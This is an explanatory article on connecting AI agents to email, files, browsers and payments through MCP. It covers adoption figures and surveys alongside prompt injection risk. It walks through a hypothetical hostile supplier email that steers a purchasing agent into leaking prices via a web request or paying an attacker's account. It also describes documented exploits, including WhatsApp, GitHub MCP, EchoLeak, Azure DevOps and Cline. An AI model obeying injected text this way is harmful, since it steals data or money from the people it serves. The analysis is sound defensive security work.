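# Why companies connect AI agents to email, files, browsers and payments despite prompt injection

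## How a connected agent works and how hostile text can take it over

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. A tool is a function the model can call, for example to read a file, send a message or make a payment. A connector is a ready-made link that gives an agent access to one outside system, such as a mailbox or a customer database, and it usually includes several tools.

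A purchasing employee at a hypothetical manufacturing firm has an assistant of this kind. It reads suppliers' emails in the purchasing mailbox, searches the company's files, browses the web and can pay invoices. Its usefulness depends on having all four connectors, because an invoice arrives by email, the agreed price is in a file, the delivery status is on a carrier's website and the payment goes through the payment system.

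### One request, from the user to a tool and back

Until late 2024, developers who wanted to give a model access to such systems generally wrote a separate link for each one. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a common standard to replace these links. Most agents now reach outside tools and data through this protocol, known as MCP. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

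Three pieces of software take part in an MCP exchange. The host is the application the employee has open, such as a chat program. It keeps the conversation, runs the language model and controls which connections exist. For each outside system, the host creates a client, a small component that communicates with exactly one server. The server is a program that wraps the outside system and offers its tools, and it can run on the employee's own laptop. A connector is roughly a server plus the login that lets it into the outside system.

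The language model is none of these three, and it never touches the mailbox or the bank directly. It produces text, and the host acts on some of that text. Suppose the employee asks what price the firm agreed for the March order of bearings. Following the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the request travels like this:

1. Each client has already asked its server for a list of tools. Every entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all servers into one registry and makes it available to the model.
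2. The host adds the employee's question to the model's context, which is the whole body of text the model works from when it produces its next words.
3. The model's output is a tool call: the name of the file-search tool, with search terms as arguments.
4. The host looks up which client handles that tool, and the client sends the call to the file server. Since the July 2026 version of the protocol each request stands alone and carries everything the server needs to process it.
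5. The server runs the search with whatever permissions the firm has given it and returns the result, in this case the text of a purchase order.
6. The host appends that text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model now either calls another tool or answers the employee.

Prompt injection enters at the last step, when the host puts what every server returns into the same context and the model bases its next tool call on that context. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, so the payment server never receives the contents of the mailbox. But a sentence that arrived through the mail server can still shape a call to the payment server, even though the two servers aren't connected.

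The Model Context Protocol does not guarantee that a person sees a tool call before it goes out. Its *Tools* (2026) page describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. The page recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. The host's developer and the firm's settings determine whether the employee gets a confirmation box.

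### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022. In the best-known early cases, the user was the attacker, trying to make a chatbot drop its rules or reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the user is innocent and the attacker never interacts with the system directly. Instead, the attacker leaves text where the model is likely to retrieve it, on a web page or in an email.

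Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Their list of possible harms included data theft, fraud and unwanted calls to other software. They also wrote that an attack "could be possible" on a personal assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages, much like the assistants companies now install.

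*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection in terms of three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. The outside source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text gains influence over the agent once it is in the context. This differs from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison complains that developers confuse the two and then dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when their own customers' data is at stake.

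The term "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it never runs the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent fix. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and it receives the employee's request and the supplier's email alike as tokens, without a separation between instructions and data.

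Developers wrap each part of a model's context in role tags, which label it as coming from the system's operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. They train the model to obey the user and to treat tool output as information, but the model does not reliably follow the tags. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Taken literally, this is a bit too strong, because role tags do mark the text.

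There is now fairly direct evidence from inside the models that text that sounds like a user's registers as a user's, whatever its label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a piece of text had. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they took user-written text from 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, and never more than about 20% of being a tool's, even though it was tagged as tool output.

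Ye and colleagues then tested whether this affects behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file while it summarised a web page, they kept the hostile command fixed and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% when it registered as most user-like. They chose the wording to spread the results out, so the 70% doesn't estimate how often attacks work in practice. The four models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they left larger ones for later work. Still, such a steep increase is hard to explain if the tags were working as intended.

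Some researchers are trying to build the missing mark between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) changes embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. It applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens alone. The same word then has a different internal form depending on whether it arrived as an instruction or as data, so the distinction no longer depends on a tag earlier in the text.

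Even a perfect mark would solve only part of the problem, though, because the supplier's email is supposed to affect what the purchasing assistant does. It contains the amount, the due date, and perhaps a note that a corrected invoice replaces an earlier one. An assistant that ignored all this would be useless. A mark could show that the note came from a supplier and not from the employee, but not whether the firm should act on the supplier's request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning they look more like plausible business correspondence than crude attempts to override the model.

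OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web, Fortune (2025) reported, even though the company sells agents and would gain if it could announce a cure. David C reaches much the same view from the government side.

### The lethal trifecta, and harm without it

How much a successful injection can do depends on what the agent is connected to. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Security people call the theft exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

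An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out of the company. An agent without private data has nothing worth taking, and an attacker has no way to steer an agent that never reads outside text. A hijacked agent with no outward channel may still open a confidential contract, but the contents stay inside the company. Removing any one of the three therefore prevents theft, even if the other two remain.

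In practice, the outward channel is the hardest part to identify. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, because the request itself can carry information to whoever runs the receiving site. A link that the agent shows the user can do the same if the user clicks it. MCP makes it easy to assemble the combination by accident, because people use it to mix tools from different sources, and someone adding a new connector may not remember what the existing ones can read.

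The purchasing assistant has the full set:

| Connector | Private data it exposes | Text from outsiders it lets in | What it can send or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing mailbox, read only | Quotes, disputes, order history | Anything sent to the address | Nothing |
| Company files | Contracts, agreed prices, supplier bank details | Invoices and PDFs that suppliers sent and staff filed | Nothing |
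| Web browser | Little | Every page it opens | Web requests, which can carry data out |
| Payment system | Payees, amounts, balances | Invoice references | Moves money |

The second row is easy to get wrong because a firm might trust its own file store, even though people outside the firm wrote a good share of what its purchasing department files.

The last row falls outside the trifecta. An agent that can spend money or change records can do harm without any private data leaving the company. David C gives a mild example in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV that gets it approved. An outsider has then controlled the firm's decision. An agent that can edit a supplier's bank details is also exposed, and the loss may come weeks later, when a human pays the next bill in good faith. For this sort of harm, the attacker needs only a way to get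 text in front of the agent and a tool the agent can use to do damage.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software, but in David C's view a language model remains confusable. The worst an injection can do is therefore whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Asking what that would be is a useful test for any proposed connector, and the answer is rather worrying for a payment system.

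### An ordinary Tuesday, and one with a hostile email

On an ordinary day, the employee asks the assistant to go through the new invoices and pay those that match their purchase orders. The host places the request in the context, and the model calls the mailbox tool. The mail server returns four messages with invoices attached, and the host adds their text to the context. For each invoice, the model calls the file-search tool, which returns the purchase order and the supplier's bank details. Three invoices match. The fourth is for goods that may not have arrived, so the model calls the browser, reads the carrier's tracking page and finds the shipment still in transit. The model then makes three payment calls, each with an amount, an account number and a reference. The payment server confirms them, and the employee reads a summary saying that three invoices were paid and one is on hold until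 delivery.

The employee made one request, and the model chose about ten tool calls in response. The content of each call after the first depended on text that earlier calls returned.

An outsider posing as a supplier now sends a fifth message to the mailbox. The employee gives the same instruction as before and need not open the message. The mail server returns it with the other four, as it is designed to, and the host adds the text to the context. The context now contains the employee's request and the attacker's text in one sequence. If the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, the task can go wrong in two ways.

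Hostile text can, for example, make the agent steal data. The model uses the file-search tool to look for something the employee never asked about, such as the prices agreed with competing suppliers. The file server receives valid credentials and a well-formed query, so it returns the documents, and their contents enter the model's context. The model then calls the browser with a web address that belongs to the attacker and includes the prices in the request, which sends them to the attacker. Each server receives only an ordinary call.

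The other attack takes fewer steps and moves no confidential files. The model makes a payment call with the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's. The call has the same name and the same kinds of argument as the three legitimate ones, so a payment server that checks only whether the call is valid and the agent is authorised will execute it. The final summary may list the payment as another paid invoice, with a plausible supplier's name.

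Criminals are already trying something like this. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), Sublime Security, a firm that sells email protection, reported in October 2026 on an invoice-fraud campaign that also carried injections aimed at email agents. The firm reported that the invoices were for around $88,000 and were addressed mostly to financial controllers.

The attack may not succeed on a given run. Models are not deterministic, so the same email may fail one day and work the next, or the model may flag it as suspicious and carry on with the real invoices. The firm can also cut connections. Removing the browser would stop the agent from leaking the prices but not from making the false payment, and removing the payment tool would do the reverse. Disconnecting the mailbox would stop this message, but carriers' web pages and filed supplier PDFs would still bring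 outsiders' text into the context, and the employee would have to go back to opening the invoices by hand.

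## What customers gain from connecting an agent to many systems

Companies connect agents to several systems mainly because a shared standard makes each connection cheaper to build, and because an agent with access to several systems can do work that a person would otherwise do by copying information between windows, such as checking an invoice against a purchase order.

### Fewer links to build

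A common standard saves more work as the number of applications and systems grows. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of 10 applications and 100 systems, which could need 1,000 links (10 × 100) if developers wrote each one separately. Under MCP, each application's developer writes the client side once and each system's owner writes a server once, for a total of 110 implementations (10 + 100).

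David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, told a developer conference in April 2026 that people adopted it because writing the same integrations repeatedly was miserable. His remarks appear in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over the protocol from Anthropic in December 2025 and promotes it.

The figure of 1,000 is a maximum, since nobody needs to link every application to every system. For a firm with one assistant and four systems, the formula gives four links without the standard and five implementations with it. The firm still gains because other people have already written most of those five implementations. Its assistant's vendor has written the client and its mail provider may offer a server, so the firm only has to set them up.

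Setting up these connections can still take a lot of work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reports that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means arranging who may log in to what and with which rights. A common message format doesn't settle those questions. Bloomberg, the financial data company, adopted MCP early and called interoperability "the easy part" in its talk abstract for MCP Dev Summit North America (2026). Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, too many to convert by hand. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it built a gateway that automatically turns their existing interfaces into MCP tools, with a language model writing the descriptions.

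### Tasks that cross systems

An agent with n systems can combine them in n(n−1)/2 pairs. The purchasing assistant has four systems, so it has six pairs. It can use the mailbox and the company files to compare an invoice with the agreed price, and the browser and the payment system to hold a payment until the goods arrive. With a fifth system it would have 10 pairs, and an agent with ten systems has 45.

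Many office tasks require information that is spread across several systems. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting. ChatGPT may check the calendar, find recent Slack messages and related emails, and read documents in Google Drive.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of value, though. Many pairs are useless, and a sensible firm connects its most useful systems first, so perhaps one or two of the nine pairs that the tenth connector adds will matter. The formula also leaves out tasks that need three systems at once, such as paying an invoice after checking it against a file. There are four possible groups of three among four systems and 120 among ten. Still, the arithmetic shows why a connector can be worth more to a firm that already has several.

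Until recently, a large set of connectors also took up space in the model's context, because the host put every tool's description there. Soria Parra said that MCP tools used to take up 22% of a 200,000-token context, or 44,000 tokens, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now searches for a tool when it needs one, and the share has fallen to almost nothing. This removed one practical reason to limit the number of connectors.

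### The same additions open routes for an attacker

A route for stealing data needs a source of untrusted text, a store of private data and a way to send data out, which together are called the lethal trifecta. For example, a hostile email could get the agent to read company files and send them out in a web request. The number of routes is the number of untrusted sources times the number of private stores times the number of ways to send data out.

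Outsiders can write directly to two of the purchasing assistant's sources, the mailbox and the web. Its two main private stores are the mailbox and the company files. Data can leave in three ways: in a web request, in a link that the assistant shows and the employee clicks, or in the reference text of a payment, which the payee can read. Each combination of source, store and exit is a separate route, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 routes.

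The firm now adds a customer database. Customers wrote some of its records, the records contain private details, and the agent can message customers through it. The database therefore adds one to each factor, so the number of routes triples from 12 to 3 × 3 × 4, or 36, while the number of pairs of systems rises from six to 10.

Suppose the firm had instead added an internal price list that only staff can edit and the agent can only read. This would also have brought the pairs to 10, but because the list is only a private store, the routes would have risen to 2 × 3 × 3, or 18. Each system adds four pairs, but the database adds 24 routes and the price list adds six, a difference the firm will miss if it only counts connectors.

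The result also depends on how strictly one counts. A careful auditor would treat the company files and the payment system as untrusted, since both hold text from suppliers, and would add the payment system's payees and balances to the private stores. That gives 36 routes (4 × 3 × 3) before the database is added and 80 (5 × 4 × 4) after.

An agent with 36 routes for leaking data isn't three times as likely to leak it as an agent with 12, because every route passes through the same model and an attacker needs only one that works. The count also leaves out payments that an attacker tricks the agent into making, which require neither private data nor a way to send it out.

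Amazon applies a version of this check to its own agents. James Hood, a senior principal engineer at Amazon Web Services, described an internal registry that sorts MCP servers by the three parts of the trifecta. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the registry also scans each agent's configuration for dangerous combinations of servers. Amazon does this before the agents cause problems, which seems the right time because each server can look harmless on its own.

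### How quickly connections have spread

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Developers who build with it normally download one of its software development kits (SDKs), and since September 2025 they have been able to list finished servers in an official registry. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* collects monthly counts from the public package registries and explains how to repeat each query:

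| Month | TypeScript SDK downloads | Python SDK downloads | New servers in the official registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 13,822 | Not available | Not yet open |
| April 2025 | 4.2 million | Not available | Not yet open |
| May 2025 | 20.9 million | Not available | Not yet open |
| November 2025 | 35.0 million | Not available | 173 |
| March 2026 | 141.9 million | Not available | 1,934 |
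| July 2026 | 202.8 million | 319.7 million | 5,069 |
| August 2026 | 225.9 million | 329.8 million | 6,516 |
| September 2026 | 241.8 million | 230.1 million | 11,845 |
| October 2026 | 295.6 million | 291.9 million | 16,264 |

In the 30 days to mid-November 2026, the two kits together had about 656 million downloads. The registry listed 64,935 servers on 15 November, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier.

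These counts agree fairly well with the figures the protocol's owners have published. On 28 July 2026, the MCP project announced a figure of "close to half a billion", which lies between the two kits' totals for June (452 million) and July (522 million). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. In May, *All Repositories*, a dashboard for the project's code, listed 143 million monthly downloads for TypeScript and 191 million for Python.

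The figure for December 2025 is harder to check because the public Python statistics go back only 180 days. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) claimed over 97 million downloads a month. The TypeScript kit accounts for 38.5 million of these, and the Python kit could well have supplied most of the rest. Soria Parra's official figure of 110 million in April 2026 looks out of date, since it is below the March count for TypeScript alone.

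Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use MCP. Software companies run automated systems that rebuild a program whenever someone changes it, and these may download every component again each time. Many people also download MCP without choosing it, because it comes with OpenAI's kit for building agents and with LangChain, a popular framework for language-model applications. The counts are also erratic. Python downloads fell by 30% between August and September 2026 and recovered most of the loss in October, while new registry listings nearly doubled in September. A change in a few large automated systems seems a likelier cause than a third of Python developers giving up on agents for a month.

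Registry listings count the servers on offer, whether or not anyone has installed them. They also miss the servers that probably matter most to companies. Soria Parra pointed out that firms connect MCP to their customer databases, ticket systems and internal wikis behind the corporate firewall, and public counts don't include those servers. Even at Anthropic, he said, the most-used internal servers connect to the knowledge base and to Slack.

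Figures on actual use are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that by August 2026, MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in August alone. The foundation gives no absolute number, and OpenAI was expanding connected tools in ChatGPT at the time. One request can also produce several calls, so calls grow faster than requests as people add connectors. A more useful figure comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. It told the Model Context Protocol project that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

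A speaker quoted by the Agentic AI Foundation estimated that only about 2% of initializations, the exchanges that open a connection between a client and a server, lead to active use of a tool. An unused connector doesn't benefit the employee, but it still adds risk because an attacker can call it as long as the agent can.

The security company Snyk scanned about 1.39 million of its customers' code repositories in June 2026 and found agent components, such as an agent framework or an MCP server, in 1,004 of 3,044 enterprise accounts, or 33% (*Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories*, Virtualization Review, 2026). Snyk also reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Snyk sells tools for finding such components, and its sample includes only customers who completed a scan, so neither percentage describes companies in general.

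### What technical leaders told Stacklok

Stacklok sells a platform for running MCP servers inside large companies. In December 2025 it surveyed 300 senior technical leaders, 100 each from financial services, retail and software, and published the results by industry. According to Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026), 78% of respondents worked in the United States, 12% in Canada and 10% in the United Kingdom. Nearly 60% worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees, and all had a significant say in AI spending.

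Stacklok asked respondents which of four stages best described their organization's use of MCP servers. Across the three industries, 29% were planning or evaluating, 30% had a pilot, 29% had limited production use and 12% had broad production use, which puts 41% in production. But the four answers add up to 100% and none of them is "no plans", so either Stacklok left out companies with no interest in MCP or those companies had to choose the nearest answer. Either way, 41% is too high an estimate for large companies as a whole. Also, only 11% of respondents were building or using MCP servers in production themselves, and 39% had no hands-on experience.

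Broad production use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was highest among software companies, at 19%, compared with 14% of retailers in Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Retail 2026* (2026). Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026) reports only 3% of financial firms in broad production and another 31% in limited production. Stacklok's web summary of the financial report is less reliable. It gives 3% as the share of firms using MCP in production at all, compared with 34% in the full report, and 12% as the share with a formal pilot, compared with 29%.

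The survey also asked which systems companies were trying to connect. Software firms most often named version control, where programmers keep their code (63%), and documentation (62%). Financial firms most often named document systems (53%), risk and compliance systems (52%) and reporting tools (52%), and 26% were trying to connect core banking or transaction systems. Much of the data in these systems is private, and at least the documents and tickets are likely to include text from outside the company.

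Leaders in both industries named security as the top obstacle, which is also the problem Stacklok's product is meant to solve. Their answers about value are more telling, because Stacklok had less reason to want them. When asked what was slowing them down, 36% of the software leaders and 26% of the financial leaders chose "proving business value", so a sizeable minority had trouble showing what connection was worth, even at companies keen enough to pass Stacklok's filter. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, reports a similar gap between interest and use. In Docker's *The State of Agentic AI*, 85% of teams knew of MCP, but most had security, configuration or management problems that kept them from large-scale deployment.

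Stacklok ran a second survey in July 2026 with the Agentic AI Foundation. *MCP Locked In Its Architecture Today. Now the Hard Part* (Ellison, 2026) reports that it covered 100 senior software engineers at American and British enterprises, and that 41% had MCP in production. The same article puts 86% of MCP usage in experiments or local development, 9% in production without governance and 5% in governed, company-wide production, which makes only 14% in production. The 41% and the 14% could both be right if the first counts companies with any production use and the second is a share of all usage, but Ellison doesn't explain. The 41% also matches the December total, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up, and the byline calls Ellison a "Forkast mind", so software may have written the article. Given these problems, it would be unwise to read a trend into the two surveys.

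### What Amazon, Bloomberg and Block report

Amazon has tens of thousands of people building software with internal tools that most AI models weren't trained on, and an agent that can't reach those tools can do little for these developers. According to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Amazon's engineers use connected agents to review tickets, handle email, process wiki pages and run command-line operations. The Agentic AI Foundation's summary of Hood's talk explains how Amazon organises this but gives no figure for time or money saved. Uber's speakers at the same conference reported figures including more than 60,000 agent runs a week and 1,800 weekly code changes from a background coding agent. These two figures measure activity and don't show how many of the changes were worth making.

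Bloomberg uses MCP in ASKB, an assistant it launched on its financial terminal in January 2026. Users previously had to find their way through hundreds or thousands of separate applications, and ASKB gives them one place to ask. Ania Musial, who heads Bloomberg's AI platform products, described ASKB in a talk that appears in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Building Trust Into the Protocol*. She stressed that MCP leaves much to the company using it, including correctness, governance and reliability. The account doesn't include any measurements of ASKB's benefits.

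Accounts differ on how much time Bloomberg saved and at what stage. Glama's *Scaling Enterprise Gen AI with MCP* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Bloomberg's Sambhav Kothari, reports that experimentation cycles fell from weeks to minutes. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that time to production fell from days to minutes. Ellison applies "weeks to minutes" to the time engineers spend configuring an agent's context. All three accounts concern the first source of value, easier integration, rather than what a user gains from the finished agent.

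Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, has published the most detail. Its staff use Goose, an agent the company built. In April 2025 Angie Jones, then head of developer relations, described Goose's connections in *MCP in the Enterprise*: Snowflake for company data, GitHub and Jira for software work, Slack and Google Drive for gathering information, and internal systems for jobs such as compliance checks. Block's engineers wrote all the servers that link Goose to these systems. The company deliberately gave up some of the possible pairs of systems by keeping Goose away from certain kinds of sensitive data and restricting whether some servers' output could be passed to other systems.

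Jones wrote that most employees reported saving 50 to 75% of their time on common tasks. According to her October 2025 slides, *The Accidental Revolution*, 75% of engineers save at least 8 to 10 hours a week. That is 20 to 25% of a 40-hour week, which fits the company-wide target of saving 25% of manual hours given in Sequoia Capital's *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*.

A later talk makes these savings look less certain. In *Building an AI Native Engineering Org*, Jones (2026) recalled that about 90% of Block's engineers were regularly using AI to generate code when the chief executive objected that nothing was reaching customers any faster. Jones checked and found that he was right. This was around the first half of 2025, roughly when employees were reporting that they saved more than half their time on common tasks. They may have spent the saved time on something else or misjudged how much they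 saved, so self-reported time savings are weak evidence that a company gets more done.

Jones concluded that engineers were still using AI mainly as a helper inside their code editors. In mid-2025 she picked 50 engineers to spend 30% of their time changing this. They wrote guidance files for the agents in Block's code repositories and made it possible to hand work to an agent directly from Slack or an issue tracker. In one case, three developers were discussing a possible bug in Slack, and one of them asked Goose for help. Goose read the conversation, found the fault in the code and offered three fixes, and the developers chose one. A code change was ready for review five minutes after the bug was first mentioned. Goose needed access to more than one system for this task, because it had to read both the conversation and the code.

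About three months into the programme, Block had 69% more AI-written code and 21 times as many automated code changes, and engineers reported a 37% increase in time saved. New connections may not explain these gains, because Goose could already reach Slack, GitHub and Jira in April 2025. The programme changed where people could summon the agent more than what it could read. Over the same months, the repositories gained their guidance files, 50 capable engineers were coaching their colleagues, and the models improved. Jones compares Block before and after the programme, without a control group. To isolate the value of the connectors, a company would have to give similar teams the same model and training, switch the connectors on for only some teams, and compare how much finished work reached customers.

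Block's engineers were soon producing three or four times as many code changes as before and got stuck reviewing them. Jones's teams had AI reviewers make a first pass and another agent fix what they found. She said this slowed the problem but didn't solve it. In *What We Learned Deploying AI within Bloomberg's Engineering Organization*, Zhang (2025) also reports that AI can write code faster than the organization can review it.

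## What has gone wrong in connected products

Security researchers have taken over connected agents many times, but there are still few documented cases of attackers doing so and harming real users. Five cases from April 2025 to July 2026 cover most of the range of incidents: three demonstrations by researchers, one serious flaw that Microsoft fixed before any known abuse, and one attack that reached thousands of downloads.

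Three of the cases happened on GitHub and Microsoft's Azure DevOps, where programmers work together. A repository holds a project's code, and a pull request is a proposed change to it. On GitHub, outsiders can usually also post issues, such as bug reports, in public repositories.

| Case | Private data within reach | Text from an outsider | Way out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp connector, April 2025 | Message history | Another server's tool description, or an incoming message | A WhatsApp message to the attacker | None (demonstration) |
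| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Private repositories | An issue in a public repository | A public pull request | None (demonstration) |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Emails, files, Teams chats | An email | A web address containing the data | None, according to Microsoft |
| Cline, February 2026 | Credentials for publishing software | The title of an issue | Commands run by the agent | About 4,000 downloads of an altered package |
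| Azure DevOps MCP server, July 2026 | Wikis of other projects | The description of a pull request | A post on the attacker's pull request | None (demonstration) |

### Demonstrations on WhatsApp, GitHub and Azure DevOps

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent with two MCP servers, linked only through the model's context. One let the agent read and send WhatsApp messages, and the other offered a random fact of the day. According to the code notes in Invariant Labs' *mcp-injection-experiments*, the fact server was harmless when it first loaded and changed its tool description the next time it loaded. The new description contained instructions for using the WhatsApp connector, and the agent sent the user's messages to the attacker's phone number.

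The security firm also showed a version of the attack that needs no hostile server. *WhatsApp MCP exploited* (Dhanave, 2025) notes that the attacker only has to be able to send the user a message. This version is more worrying for a company, which can vet the servers it installs but not everyone who writes to it. No single vendor could have fixed either problem. The connector came from a personal GitHub account, not from WhatsApp, and it worked as intended.

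Seven weeks later, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reported a similar problem with GitHub's official server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* gives the example of a user who works on one public and one private repository through Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The attacker posts an issue in the public repository. When the agent reads the issue, it opens the private repository with the user's access rights and publishes what it finds in a public pull request. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* pointed out that this one server supplies all three parts of the trifecta.

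Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs called the GitHub MCP vulnerability an architectural problem rather than a bug in the server's code, according to DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. Developers can avoid the attack by checking each action before they approve it, but the two researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". A list of approved tools wouldn't have helped, because the user had approved every tool the agent used, as Arora notes in *Exfil through an approved tool*. Arora found no reply from GitHub, even after someone reproduced the attack in August 2025.

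That same month, GitHub (2025) added a related safeguard, which scans the server's tool calls for secrets such as passwords and access keys. At first it covered only public repositories, and GitHub warned that it would not stop leaks of other data. A plan for an unreleased product, for example, would still get through. Maple, in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub*, knew of no active attacks when the finding came out.

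Fourteen months after the GitHub demonstration, researchers found much the same weakness in Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how an attacker with access to one project writes a pull request with text in its description that the website doesn't display. A developer with wider access asks an agent to review the request. The server passes the whole description to the agent, which retrieves confidential wiki pages from another project and posts them on the attacker's pull request. The attacker needs access to at least one project, so is probably an insider, a contractor or someone with a stolen login. That is a much smaller group than everyone who can post an issue on GitHub.

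Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model tell it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and the output of pipelines (automated build processes), but not to pull request descriptions. Such gaps are easy to leave because someone has to remember to apply the defence to every tool that returns text. The researchers also said that spotlighting makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the report, which means it accepted the finding and ranked it, but it may not have fixed the problem.

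Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four more findings from separate research teams in about ten days that July. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The other extension faked a mouse click, so this was not a prompt injection, but the user's data was just as exposed. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok was still leaking chats through a flaw that researchers had reported in June. It also reported that a similar attack had extracted a password through Microsoft 365 Copilot.

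### EchoLeak and the four months before its repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant material from a user's work accounts. To exploit the EchoLeak vulnerability, an attacker only had to send the user an email. If Copilot retrieved it, instructions in the email could make Copilot put private data in a web address and send it to the attacker's server. Rankiteo's *Aim Security* lists Outlook emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams chats among the data at risk.

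Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the data leaves when the user clicks a link. EchoLeak didn't need the click. According to Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, it also evaded two defences Microsoft had put in place against such attacks, a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a filter that removes links. Each defence may well have stopped cruder attempts.

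Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Customers didn't have to do anything, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. This is an advantage over the GitHub case, where safety depended on how carefully each developer approved actions.

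Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own records, so its statement is better evidence than an outsider's guess, though the company benefits from making it. Customers had little chance of checking. Copilot's default settings had exposed them, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports, and Microsoft knew about the vulnerability for about four months before they did.

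### Cline, and victims of hostile add-ons

Cline makes a popular coding agent. It also used an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues in its GitHub repository. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, any GitHub user could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands and change files.

The sorting agent didn't hold the credentials for publishing Cline's software, so a list of everything the agent could read would not have included them. An attacker who controlled the agent could still get them (Willison, 2026). The sorting job and the nightly release job shared a cache, a store of files kept to avoid downloading them again. The attacker could plant something in the cache that would expose the release job's credentials when that job later loaded it.

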